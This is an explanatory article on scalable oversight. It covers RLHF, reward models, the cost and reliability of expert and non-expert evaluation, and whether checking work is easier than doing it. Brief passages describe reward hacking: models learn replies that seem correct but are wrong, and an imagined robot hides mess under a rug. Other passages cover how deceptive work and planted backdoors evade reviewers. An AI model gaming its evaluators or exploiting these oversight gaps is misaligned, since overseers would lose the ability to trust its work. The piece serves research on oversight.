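# Why supervising AI systems gets harder as they grow more capable: what expert and non-expert evaluation costs and what it misses

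## How people's judgements are used to train AI systems

Developers train the language models behind chat assistants in stages. A model first learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. This makes it fluent and gives it a great deal of knowledge, but predicting text is different from doing what a user asks, and a model with only this training often makes things up or ignores instructions. Developers therefore hire people to read the model's outputs and record which ones are good, then train the model further to produce the kind of output those people approve of.

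A person in this role is an *evaluator*, and each judgement they record is a *label*. A label can be "correct", a score from one to seven, or "A is better than B".

A short program can determine who won a game of Go, so a model can train on the results of millions of games without human evaluation. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) point out in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* that most useful tasks have no such automatic training signal. For those tasks, the signal usually comes from people, which works as long as they can tell good work from bad. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike illustrated the problem with a graph in which the tasks that AI systems can attempt get harder as AI progresses, while the tasks that people can reliably evaluate do not. Researchers use the term *scalable oversight* for methods meant to keep supervision reliable when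 the supervised system is more capable than the unaided supervisor.

### One label, from prompt to trained model

The standard way to use labels to shape a model's behaviour is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method in detail. The team at OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3, a next-word predictor, into InstructGPT, a model that followed instructions. They hired about 40 contractors as evaluators after a screening test.

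Suppose a user asks for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career. The model writes two replies, A and B. An evaluator reads both, tries to work out what the user wanted, weighs whether each reply is helpful, true and harmless, and records that A is better, which counts as one label. To collect labels faster, Ouyang and colleagues had evaluators rank between four and nine replies at a time. A ranking of K replies contains K(K − 1)/2 such comparisons, so four replies give six and nine give 36.

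Nobody can afford to have a person read every reply a model writes during training. Reinforcement learning needs too many attempts; Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, mention systems that took weeks of play to learn one Atari game. The labels therefore go into a second model, the *reward model*, which learns to predict what evaluators would choose. It takes a prompt x and a reply y and returns a single number, r(x, y). The difference between two replies' numbers stands for the log odds that an evaluator prefers one to the other:

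P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

If the two replies have equal scores, the predicted chance that the evaluator prefers A is 50%. It rises to about 73% if A leads by one point and about 88% if A leads by two. Training adjusts the reward model until it gives high probability to the choices the evaluators made (formally, it minimises the average of −log P over all recorded comparisons). The evaluator's vote for A slightly raises the scores of A and replies like it, and slightly lowers the scores of B and replies like it.

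In the last step, the language model gets new prompts, about 31,000 in this case, with no human labels. It writes a reply to each, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, because optimizing too hard for the score leads to replies that the reward model overrates. The verdict on the career advice now slightly affects the scores of many replies that no person has read.

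The formula includes which reply the evaluator picked, but not whether it was true. If the evaluator picked A because of a confident false claim, fitting the formula still raises A's score relative to the other reply's, and a model trained on such scores can learn to write replies that seem correct even when they are wrong.

Even on these fairly ordinary requests, the labels were noisy. The evaluators who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. The team also split the evaluators into groups and tested reward models on a group whose labels they had not been trained on. The models predicted that group's choices correctly 69.6% of the time. The method still worked well enough that evaluators preferred the replies of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

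InstructGPT is an old system now, and developers also use sources of feedback other than human labels. In Constitutional AI, for example, a model generates feedback by applying written principles. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes this as a partial substitute for continuous human judgement. People still have to write the principles and check the quality of the feedback.

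### Other uses of judgement, and how to count mistakes

Developers ask people for example answers as well as comparisons. The InstructGPT contractors wrote example answers before they ranked any, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. Writing an answer is harder than choosing between two because the writer has to be able to do the task, and a model that only imitates will rarely perform much better than the people it copies.

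People also test the finished model. The InstructGPT evaluators scored replies to held-out prompts from one to seven and answered yes-or-no questions about them, such as whether a reply had invented facts. The team dropped a question about whether a reply was "potentially harmful" because answering it took too much guessing about how somebody would later use the text. Mostly the same pool of contractors supplied the training labels and the test scores, so a kind of error that they cannot see will be rewarded in training and then pass the test, and collecting more labels from them will not fix this. Ouyang and colleagues also brought in a second group of evaluators who had produced no training data, and that group liked InstructGPT about as much. Adding a second group guards against the quirks of one team, but it does less to catch mistakes that most people would make.

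People also judge whether to approve models and their output. Staff read test results before they release a model, and software engineers read code that a model has written before it goes into a product. A wrong judgement at this stage has an immediate effect because no training run comes in between.

The same few terms describe evaluators' mistakes in all these uses. To identify a mistake, a researcher needs a *reference answer*, which is the answer or verdict treated as true when scoring other judgements. The invented counts below are for an evaluator who judges 100 outputs, 70 of them right and 30 wrong according to the reference answers.

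| | Output is right | Output is wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator accepts | 63 | 12 (false acceptances) | 75 |
| Evaluator rejects | 7 (false rejections) | 18 | 25 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

A *false acceptance* (a false positive in statistics) is a wrong output judged right, and a *false rejection* (a false negative) is a right output judged wrong. The *catch rate* is the share of real errors that the evaluator finds, here 18 out of 30, or 60%. This evaluator gives the correct verdict 81 times in 100, but somebody who accepted everything without reading it would be correct 70 times and catch no errors.

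*Agreement*, the share of cases in which evaluators give the same verdict, has a similar trap, because two people who accept everything agree perfectly. Statistics such as Cohen's kappa correct for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Evaluators in the InstructGPT project agreed 72.6% of the time. If evaluators choosing at random between two replies would agree half the time, that is a kappa of roughly 0.45, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The reference answer can also be wrong. When an evaluator spots a real flaw that the reference answer omits, the table records a false rejection.

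### Two ways a judgement can be hard

People who say that AI output is becoming harder to judge may mean that evaluators couldn't judge it even with unlimited time, or that they could, but judging every output would cost more than anyone will pay.

Concern about supervising AI systems began with the time that human evaluation takes. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) used the phrase "scalable oversight" in discussing an imaginary robot that cleans offices. The robot's designers would like to reward it according to how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours. That takes too long to do for every training example, so they rely on quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible. A robot rewarded for leaving no visible dirt could learn to push the mess under the rug. The robot should also throw away stray sweet wrappers and keep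 stray phones. It could tell which objects to keep by asking everyone in the office about each one, but only if people put up with being asked. People could judge all of this work correctly if they had enough time, so the paper proposed giving the robot their accurate verdict on a small fraction of its attempts and letting it learn which quick checks predict that verdict.

Two years later, Christiano and colleagues described the other difficulty, that some tasks are "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. One person can neither do the work nor take in enough of it to judge someone else's. Growth figures would eventually give some evidence about an economic policy, but waiting several years for them is far too slow for training. Leike and colleagues wrote that direct evaluation might fail because the output is extremely technical,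 like raw machine code, or because its effects are delayed, like those of a new gene released into an ecosystem. Yet one of their main examples was a fantasy novel written by an AI system, which is hard to judge mostly because somebody has to read all of it. Both groups proposed that AI systems should help the evaluator.

Later work has put more emphasis on the capability of the systems being supervised. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, define the problem as supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the relevant skills. *The Oversight Game* (2025) and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* both credit the 2016 paper with raising the problem of systems more capable than their evaluators, although that paper mainly discussed supervision on a limited budget. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the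 field, lists both the high cost of frequent evaluation and the complexity of the behaviour being evaluated. The budget problem has received less attention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports finding no literature on how people could keep up with large volumes of AI work, such as research projects in which AI systems write the code and run the experiments. It also reports finding no documented case of a leading laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production.

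Shlegeris (2024), in a forum post titled *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, argues that the cost of human evaluation is the more central case. He pictures AI systems that take a great many actions, each of which a person could eventually understand after a long investigation. In an example from the discussion below the post, an AI system changes a large program to fix a bug and submits the change for review. The reviewer has to understand the relevant parts of the program, the purpose of the change and the tests that came with it, and perhaps read through everything the system did along the way. The reviewer must judge how good the fix is and whether it does harm, but need not know the best possible fix. A person could do all of this for one change, but oversight is limited by the budget per action, meaning how much human labour a developer will spend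 on each.

The labour needed to train a reward model depends on how long each judgement takes. The InstructGPT reward model drew on about 33,000 prompts. At five minutes per prompt, ranking the replies would take roughly 2,750 hours, or less than a year and a half of one person's work. At five hours per prompt, it would take roughly 165,000 hours, or more than 80 working years.

Shlegeris grants that the distinction between "too expensive" and "impossible" disappears at the extreme, since some action could be so subtle that checking it would consume the project's entire budget. He thinks this extreme is the wrong case to focus on, because he expects much of the danger to come from early systems that are not far above human ability. A developer who spent the whole budget on one action of such a system could very probably judge it, but the usual budget per action would let bad ones through.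 The argument is only as strong as this forecast about how AI develops, though the practical questions in the post don't depend on it. If larger models learn more from each label, developers may do better with far fewer and far more careful labels, and he would like somebody to measure the trade-off. Delay also matters, separately from the number of labels, because an AI system that needs approval before each risky step must wait while the reviewer reads.

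Whether a task is impossible to evaluate or just slow and expensive depends partly on who is judging. Here, an *expert* is an evaluator who could do the task competently without help, and a *non-expert* is one who could not. A non-expert can't evaluate a contract in an unfamiliar language however long they spend on it, but a bilingual lawyer can do it in an afternoon for a fee. Hiring experts makes such tasks possible to evaluate, though it takes time and money, and it works only as long as there are experts to hire.

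### Sandwiching

Research on the first kind of difficulty is hard to evaluate, because when nobody can judge an output, researchers can't tell whether a new method of supervision worked. *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) suggested a way around this problem, starting from the example of health advice. GPT-3 had absorbed a vast amount about symptoms and remedies, probably enough to give better advice than strangers on Reddit, but by default it tended to continue the text as a random internet user would. Cotra asked how people who know less about medicine than the model could get its best advice, and how they would know that they had.

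Her design, *sandwiching*, places a model between two groups of people, one less capable than the model at some task and one more capable. The less capable group has to supervise the model well enough to match the result the more capable group would have achieved. People who cannot program might try to train a model to write short functions, or people who know almost no French might try to train a translator. They may use any method they can devise, including getting help from other models or splitting the work into small pieces.

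Bowman and colleagues described the procedure as two loops. In the inner loop, non-experts work on the model until they are convinced that it performs well. Experts check it only after that. In the outer loop, the researchers revise the method and repeat the process. The inner loop must exclude the experts and anything they have written, because the non-experts stand in for all of humanity facing a system that no expert can check. The aim is a method that gets through the inner loop correctly on the first attempt, without anyone to catch mistakes afterwards. Cotra also wanted researchers to argue or show that the human effort would not have to grow much if each piece of work took ten or a hundred times longer to evaluate.

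The first trial, by Bowman and colleagues, used simplified conditions. Existing answer keys replaced live experts, and participants could question a chat assistant but not retrain it. The two tasks happen to match the two kinds of difficulty. One used specialised exam questions, for which participants lacked the knowledge. The other allowed five minutes per question about stories of around 5,000 words, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read, so competent readers became non-experts because they lacked time. Participants did better with the assistant than without it. Finding real non-experts was difficult. In each group of five, one person working alone scored far above the others (84% against 57% on the exam questions) and also beat the model. The researchers left both of these people out of the results.

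Sandwiching only works where there are experts who can be trusted, a limit that Leike raised in his talk. He preferred a test in which researchers plant a flaw in a real answer, show evaluators either the original or the flawed version at random, and count how often they find the flaw. No expert has to judge the whole answer, because the researchers know which flaw they planted. An audience member objected that evaluators might learn to spot the tampering rather than the error. Leike agreed that the flaws should look like naturally occurring ones, which he expected to be difficult to achieve.

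## What one judgement costs

Sandwiching trials and planted flaws both require paying people to read a model's work. The cost is the product of a few numbers, several of which rise as the work gets longer and more specialised.

### From hours to dollars

Suppose a developer wants people to judge n items, such as chat answers or reports. Each item goes to k evaluators, who each spend h hours on it and earn w dollars an hour. Quality control then throws out some of the labels and leaves a usable share s. Recruiting and training the evaluators costs a further F dollars for the whole project. The average cost is:

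cost per item = (h × w × k) / s + F / n

The table compares two invented jobs, leaving out quality control and recruitment for the moment.

| | Chat answer | Specialist report |
|---|---|---|
| Time per judgement | 3 minutes | 4 hours |
| Hourly pay | $20 | $125 |
| Evaluators per item | 3 | 3 |
| Cost per item | $3 | $1,500 |
| Cost of 10,000 items | $30,000 | $15 million |
| Working time for 10,000 items | 1,500 hours | 120,000 hours |

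The specialist report costs 500 times as much as the chat answer. Higher pay multiplies the cost by 6.25 and longer reading by 80, so hiring cheaper evaluators would save less than one might expect. At $20 an hour, three people reading the report for four hours each would still cost $240, assuming anyone at that rate could judge it. A team of 40 would need about a week to judge the chat answers and about a year and a half to judge the reports.

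If quality control rejects one label in five, s is 0.8 and the developer pays for 1.25 labels for each one it can use. The cost rises to $3.75 for a chat answer and $1,875 for a report. Giving each of the 40 evaluators ten paid hours of training would add 80 cents to each chat answer, which is more than a fifth of its cost, and $5 to each report, which is less than 1%.

Checking the labels takes labour too. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026), a Chinese news article, follows a copywriter under the name Katya. She wrote questions that a user might ask a chatbot, then an ideal answer to each, then a detailed list of criteria that made the answer ideal. Each task took a few hours, and other people then reviewed her work. If a reviewer on the same pay spends one hour on every four-hour judgement, the cost of each judgement rises by a quarter. According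 to the article, AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars to write criteria like Katya's for work that, unlike code, a computer cannot test.

Developers also pay the firm that finds the evaluators. Mercor, a San Francisco company founded in 2023, recruits professionals for AI laboratories, and its clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic. *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, an article on the Swedish business site Dagens PS, reports that Mercor pays out more than $4 million a day, according to the company's site, and that its annualized gross revenue passed $2 billion in June. If the two figures describe the same period, about 73 cents of each dollar that clients pay goes to the people doing the work. At that ratio, $1,500 in pay for one report would cost the developer roughly $2,050.

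### What evaluators earn

Most published pay figures come from recruiters' advertisements. Dagens PS takes its rates from Mercor's pages and from Fast Company's interview with Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* and Fortune (2026) also quote Mercor's postings. Two short items, PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* and Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*, relay Bloomberg's reporting on several recruiters. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026), an academic paper, provides the figure for oncologists.

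| Who | Dollars per hour | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| People doing simple tasks | 12–25 | Dagens PS |
| AI trainers on average | 31 | Mercor's compilation from job sites, in Dagens PS |
| Bilingual experts | from 10 | Mercor's postings, in Fortune |
| Video editors | up to 45 | Mercor's posting, in Mint |
| Lawyers | 60–150 | Mercor's advertisements, in Dagens PS |
| Doctors | 110–250 | Mercor's advertisements, in Dagens PS |
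| Mercor's experts on average | 111, or about 125 | Mercor's site and Foody, in Dagens PS |
| Condensed matter physicists | 170 | Recruiters' advertisements, in PYMNTS |
| Civil rights attorneys | up to 400 | Recruiters' advertisements, in PYMNTS |
| Oncologists | up to 500 | Unell and colleagues |
| Startup chief executives and venture capital partners | up to 1,000 | Surge AI's offer, in Slashdot |

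Advertised "up to" rates are maximums, and the companies that publish them want to attract applicants and impress investors. Some workers report much lower pay. Dagens PS cites the Finnish broadcaster Yle on a company that promised Swedish-speaking evaluators €26 an hour or more, while workers on LinkedIn described pay as low as €3. The averages are more useful, although Mercor supplied those too. They put an expert's pay at roughly four times that of an ordinary AI trainer.

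Experts have other ways to earn a living, which limits how far their pay for evaluation can fall. Arshom Foroutan, a doctor who works through Mercor, said that the hourly rate matched what he earned in medicine. A developer who wants doctors, lawyers or engineers as evaluators has to offer something close to what they earn in their professions.

The $500 an hour for oncologists is an upper figure, twice the top of Mercor's advertised range for doctors. Unell and colleagues cite *CancerGUIDE* (2025), an earlier study led by Unell, for this figure. Physicians in that study read notes on patients with lung cancer and traced each patient's path through the decision tree in a set of treatment guidelines, which took an average of 46.5 minutes per case. At $500 an hour, one physician's label for one case would cost about $388. The physicians came through data vendors, whose fees may explain part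 of the gap between this rate and Mercor's.

*Metric Match*, by Unell and colleagues, presents a way to choose which medical texts experts should score when estimating how closely an AI system's scores match theirs. In its example, 25 texts chosen this way gave as accurate an estimate as 50 random ones. The paper assumed that experts spend five minutes per text at $500 an hour, or $41.67 a label, so needing 25 fewer labels saved $1,041.67. At $20 an hour, the same reduction would save about $42, which would hardly justify a new method.

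### Whether experts are scarce

Foody told Fast Company, according to Dagens PS, that AI laboratories want three to four times as many experts as Mercor can supply. He also said the company had more than 100,000 doctors, lawyers, engineers and researchers in its network. Far fewer seem to be working at any one time, since Mercor's own count, reported by 凤凰网, is about 30,000 people a week. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) reports that Foody plans to enlarge the pool "by many orders of magnitude", and just two orders of magnitude above the weekly count would be three million people.

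The claim of a shortage comes from a company that sells what it says is scarce, and workers' accounts give some evidence against it. Bianet, a news site, describes a communications expert it calls Victoria, who was evaluating a leading laboratory's model through one of these firms. The client cut the time allowed for each task, and she lost the pay for any task that ran over. The project's workforce also tripled, and people ended up refreshing their screens in the hope of finding an unclaimed task. Victoria's work fell from 20 hours a week to a total of three hours over her last two weeks. Katya's first project stopped two days after she started, and a supervisor cancelled it a few days later.

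There can be too many writers and too few oncologists at the same time, and a laboratory that needs 300 tax lawyers in March may need none in April. Screening also restricts supply. Mercor says it accepts 1 to 2% of applicants, and Bianet found people with doctorates among those who could not get a contract and did not know why. Every applicant must first pass a video interview with an AI system that assesses, among other things, how they speak. The low acceptance rate therefore doesn't show that all the rejected applicants were unqualified.

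Demand for the best experts probably does exceed supply, because the required level of expertise keeps rising. Mercor's experts write clinical cases, legal questions and mathematical problems hard enough to make a model fail, then correct its answer. Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician at the University of Leicester, does similar work for Surge AI, another supplier of training data. He writes problems that he is convinced no model will solve for two years, gives them to the latest version of ChatGPT, and sees the answer half an hour later. If the job is to find problems that models fail, Grechuk now produces fewer usable ones per hour, which has the same effect on the cost as a fall in s.

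High pay also attracts people who cut corners. A Mercor spokeswoman told Mint that the company had caught some contractors using AI to write their critiques of AI. The developer then pays an expert's rate for a model's output. Mercor requires time-tracking software. *CancerGUIDE* banned the use of AI, enforced this with periodic screenshots, and checked each physician's certification against official registries. Such measures add to the cost of a label, but they add less than a batch of worthless labels would.

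Cutting the time per task, as Victoria's client did, lowers the cost the formula gives but doesn't make the judgement easier. An expert who needs an hour but gets 20 minutes has to skim, and the invoice doesn't show what they missed.

### More items or more evaluators

A developer with enough money for 1,000 labels can have 1,000 items judged once each, or 100 items judged ten times each. If the aim is a plain average, such as the share of a model's answers that people approve of, the first option is better. Suppose each evaluator judges one item. The expected squared error of the average is then

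V(items) / n + V(people) / (n × k)

where V(items) measures how much the items differ from one another and V(people) how much evaluators differ over the same item. The budget fixes n × k, so the second term stays the same however the developer splits the money, and the first term shrinks as n grows.

More evaluators per item are useful when it matters how divided people are. Suppose 60% of people would call each comment in a test set toxic. Model A predicts a 60–40 split for every comment, and model B predicts that everybody will say "toxic". One way to score the models is *total variation*, which here is the gap between the predicted and observed shares of people who say "toxic". The models' average scores depend on how many evaluators rate each comment.

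| Evaluators per comment | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| 11 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| Everybody | 0 | 0.40 |

A single evaluator always produces a split of 100–0. Model A is exactly right but gets the worse score, and adding more comments with one evaluator each would only make the wrong result look more certain. Majority votes have a milder form of this problem. On one of these comments, a panel of three will return the minority's verdict about 35% of the time, and a panel of 11 about 25%.

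Researchers at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology studied this choice systematically. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiments, and two of the team gave a plainer account in *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026). They built a simulator that imitates how people labelled several real datasets. It generates human labels and the outputs of two models, one of which is worse by a controlled amount (The Decoder, *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds*). The researchers then checked whether a test would detect the difference at p < 0.05, meaning that two equally good models would show so large a gap less than 5% of the time. They tried thousands of combinations, from 100 to 50,000 items and from one to 500 evaluators per item.

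The real labels came from four collections:

- Toxicity has 107,620 social media comments and 17,280 evaluators.
- DICES has 350 chatbot conversations, which 123 evaluators rated on 16 aspects of safety.
- D3code has 4,554 items that 4,309 people in 21 countries rated for offensiveness.
- Jobs has 2,000 tweets about work, with five evaluators answering three questions on each.

Korn and Welty report that the usual one, three or five evaluators per item are often too few, and that a reliable comparison often takes more than ten. The best way to split labels between items and evaluators depends on the measure. Extra items help more if the measure is only whether a model matches the majority vote, while extra evaluators help more if it compares the whole spread of opinion, as total variation does. With a suitable measure and split, around 1,000 labels in total could be enough, while a bad split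 could give unreliable results even with more labels.

Pandita and colleagues found that 1,000 labels were enough for every dataset on at least one measure, but other measures may need far more. An earlier simulation, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), found that a test with 1,000 items needed at least 25 evaluators per item, or 25,000 labels in total, when it scored models by mean absolute error (the average size of the gap between the model's score and the human one). Comparing models of similar quality takes even more labels, because the difference between them is smaller. The published version (2026) concludes that even five to ten responses per item are too few for many common measures.

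These budgets grow again when a simulation accounts for evaluators' habits. A strict evaluator is strict on every item, so a developer learns less from 50 labels by that person than from one label each by 50 people. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) compared simulations with and without tracking each evaluator across items. On the DICES conversations, with mean absolute error as the metric, tracking raised the best number of evaluators per item from 40 to 100.

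At $1 a label for chat answers, going from 1,000 labels to 25,000 raises the cost from $1,000 to $25,000, which a large developer would barely notice. At $500 a label for the specialist report, the same increase raises the cost from $500,000 to $12.5 million. Few teams will pay ten experts to judge each report, let alone 25, so tests of specialised work are likely to have the fewest judgements per item.

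The study mostly covers questions on which people can legitimately disagree, such as whether a remark is offensive. It also looks at tests that compare models, so a reward model's training data may call for a different split. Adding evaluators averages out differences between people, but ten non-experts who don't know the right dose of a drug may all approve a wrong one.

### Judging outside one's field

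Google's contractors ran into this problem in December 2024. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, relaying a report by TechCrunch, describes a change in the instructions for contractors at GlobalLogic, an outsourcing firm, who evaluated Google's Gemini AI models. The old guidelines told them to skip any prompt that required critical expertise they lacked, such as coding or mathematics. The new ones reportedly read, "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Contractors were to rate the parts they understood and note that they didn't know the subject. They could still skip a prompt if much of the information was missing, or if the content was harmful and required a special consent form.

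One contractor objected that skipping had been a way to pass a prompt to someone better able to judge it. But passing it on costs money, because the firm has to find that person and pay their rate. If nobody suitable is available, the prompt goes unjudged, and the test gradually loses its hardest questions. Under the new rule, the firm avoids both the expense and the loss of questions by accepting a label from whoever is available.

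Google replied that its evaluators give feedback on style, format and other matters as well as on content. It said the ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but in aggregate help the company measure how well its systems work. A spokesperson added that the change would not necessarily affect Gemini's accuracy, because contractors were rating only the parts they understood.

Google's reply is reasonable about layout and tone. Somebody with no medical training can tell that an answer about heart drugs is badly organised. But a score for organisation doesn't measure whether the doses are right, and an average that mixes such scores with ratings of content will be too high for an answer that is tidy but wrong. The contractors' notes would allow Google to separate the two kinds of rating, but its statement did not say whether it does so. Even though the ratings have no direct effect on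 the algorithms, errors that contractors cannot see will still be missing from the company's measurements.

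## When checking work is easier than doing it

A contractor who can't tell whether an answer about heart drugs gives the right doses probably couldn't have written it either. In other cases, people can recognise good work that they couldn't have produced. Research on scalable oversight relies heavily on this ability, because it could let people supervise systems that outperform them.

In their 2018 research plan, Leike and colleagues explicitly assumed that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. "Easier" could mean less labour, less effort or fewer insights. They noted that the assumption can fail for yes-or-no questions, where checking a bare "yes" may take as much work as answering the question. They expected it to hold if the evaluator also asks for an explanation, because an explanation is typically easier to check than to devise.

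Leike argued at more length that checking work is easier than doing it in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), written while he was at OpenAI. Football fans can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and shoppers can compare smartphones without being able to build one. Companies spend far less time judging employees than the employees spend working, and if those judgements were worthless, promotions and firings would be essentially random. His most specific example is NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Writing a paper for it takes perhaps 1,000 hours or more, while four reviews at three hours each take 12. When two committees judged the same papers, they agreed on 77% of accept-or-reject decisions.

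The 77% agreement is less impressive than it looks, because committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time. Corrected for chance, 77% would be a kappa of only about 0.39. Agreement also doesn't show that the accepted papers were correct. Leike concludes only that the principle seems to hold at least for the task of writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS.

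*GDPval* (2025), a test that uses real tasks from professional work, compares the time spent doing and checking work more directly. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) works through its figures. An expert needed 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes, or 27% as long, to assess a model's version. GPT-5 wrote its drafts in about 4.5 minutes. If an expert reviews every draft, the work can go at most 3.56 times faster, and a model that wrote instantly would raise this limit only to about 3.7. Graders preferred GPT-5's draft to the expert's own work 39% of the time. If the expert redoes all the other tasks from scratch, the speed-up falls to 1.12 times. This comparison slightly understates the time saved because *GDPval* leaves out the time that people commonly spend reviewing each other's work. It also overstates the benefit by assuming that the reviewer never misses anything.

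### Puzzles, fridges and the limits of an analogy

Computer science defines this idea precisely. A problem is in the class P if a computer can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. It is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly, whether or not it can find one. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that P and NP differ, which would mean that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but slow to find. Leike uses P and NP as his standard example of checking being easier than doing.

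The analogy with P and NP supports the hope that people can supervise AI by checking its work less than it seems to, because NP contains only problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. Even a proof that P and NP differ wouldn't show how many of the tasks people care about are like that. *The Future of Facts* (2026) distinguishes this computational gap from the gap between recognising a name in a list and recalling it, and from the gap between recognising the brilliance of Shakespeare's prose and being able to match it. Neither of these other two comes with an exact test. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out that when the check is only an approximate judgement of quality, choosing the best of many outputs raises the expected quality of the chosen output but doesn't guarantee that it is correct.

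John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks most real problems are outside NP, the class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he imagines shopping for a fridge. He has no idea how to write a test that only the best fridge for him, judged by his own long-term values, would pass. He also couldn't check an AI system's mathematical proof that a fridge was the best, because he doesn't understand his values well enough to tell whether the proof makes the right assumptions about them.

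Wentworth believes this is normal. He expects that if he thoroughly researched a random object in his house, such as his keyboard or carpet, he would find flaws he had never noticed and would gladly have paid to fix. Buyers don't know what to look for, so manufacturers have little reason to avoid these flaws. He expects the same when people delegate AI safety research to AI systems. He says this is the main reason he is more pessimistic than Paul Christiano, who, as Wentworth understands him, thinks people can generally check such work.

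One reader of the post objected that nobody has stated choosing a fridge as a computational problem, so classes such as NP don't apply to it. Another argued that a buyer only needs the fridge to make life better, even if unlimited research could find faults in it. This reader added that people gain enormously from using things others have made, and had usually found, on learning more about a popular product, that it was better thought out than it had seemed.

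Both sides can be right about household goods and still disagree about AI, partly because they differ on how good the delegated work has to be. A mediocre chair is much better than no chair, but a safety method that fails in a way nobody thought to check could be worse than none if people rely on it. Wentworth says his view is testable, but that testing it would be expensive because somebody would have to investigate a great many products in depth.

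Leike accepts that checking work is sometimes harder than doing it. Signing your name is easier than telling whether a scribble is your signature. Shoppers can't measure what is in a nutritional supplement without laboratory equipment, and many supplements don't contain what their makers claim. He also warns that work designed to deceive may be much harder to check than honest work. For example, someone who controls the random numbers used in training a model can plant a backdoor in it, and a reviewer who doesn't know this trick will miss the backdoor.

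### From a sudoku to a ten-year plan

The hope holds for sudoku. To check a completed grid, a person confirms that the printed clues are unchanged and that each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes contains every digit from 1 to 9. This takes a few minutes and no skill at sudoku. Wentworth's objection does not apply because the rules cover everything anyone wants from a solution.

Tests that cover every possible input can show that a program's results are right, provided that the expected results in the tests are correct. A function that adds two whole numbers between 0 and 255 has 65,536 possible inputs, and a computer can try them all almost instantly. A function that adds two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible inputs, which is too many to try. Tests of ordinary software are almost always incomplete for the same reason.

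Checking a program may be harder than writing it when the program must have no security holes. Wentworth imagines a contractor sending him a large piece of C code. He would learn little from testing it with normal inputs, because an attacker will look for an input that the tests left out. If the code might be malicious, he can't safely run it before reviewing it, and Leike concedes that in such a case rewriting the program could be easier than finding the flaw. A computer could check a proof of security, but Wentworth expects that stating exactly what the code should do would take at least as much work as writing the code.

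Rice's theorem, a result in computer science, implies that no procedure can answer questions like this for every possible program. Reviewers can partly avoid this limit because they don't have to accept every program. As one of Wentworth's readers observed, a good reviewer who can't follow some code sends it back and asks for an explanation or a simpler version. This doesn't help when the reviewer wrongly believes the code is clear.

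A ten-year plan for a country's economy is even harder to check. An evaluator can check whether the budget adds up, but whether the plan will work depends on future events and on how millions of people respond. Jason Wei (2025) gives a simpler example in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in seconds, but finding out whether it benefits people in general would take years. Even after ten years, an evaluator of the economic plan wouldn't know what would have happened under a different one, and people would still disagree about what counts as success. In his talk, Leike doubted that anyone has a good system for identifying good economic policy. Writing a good plan is also hard, but writing one that an evaluator can't fault is much easier.

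### Why accepting takes more work than rejecting

An output with many parts is right only if every part that matters is right, so an evaluator can reject it after finding one error. One repeated digit in a row is enough to reject a sudoku solution, and one working attack is enough to reject a program that is supposed to be secure. To accept the program, the evaluator has to rule out every attack, and if they find none, either the code is secure or the search was poor.

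Leike's case for giving evaluators AI assistance relies on flaws being easy to confirm. Finding a bug in a large program is hard, but checking one is much easier if an assistant names the input that triggers it and the lines responsible. But a list of real bugs doesn't show that there are no others. In a later talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike described an experiment at OpenAI in which people judged code without running it. Those who saw a model's critiques did better on average, but the difference was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

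Rejecting a piece of work also may not show where the fault lies. Wentworth imagines 100 workers who each make one part of a product that fails at launch. The failure shows that something was wrong, but working out whose part it was would be another large and expensive project. Similarly, labeling a long output "wrong" is a weak training signal because the label carries little information about which step the model should change.

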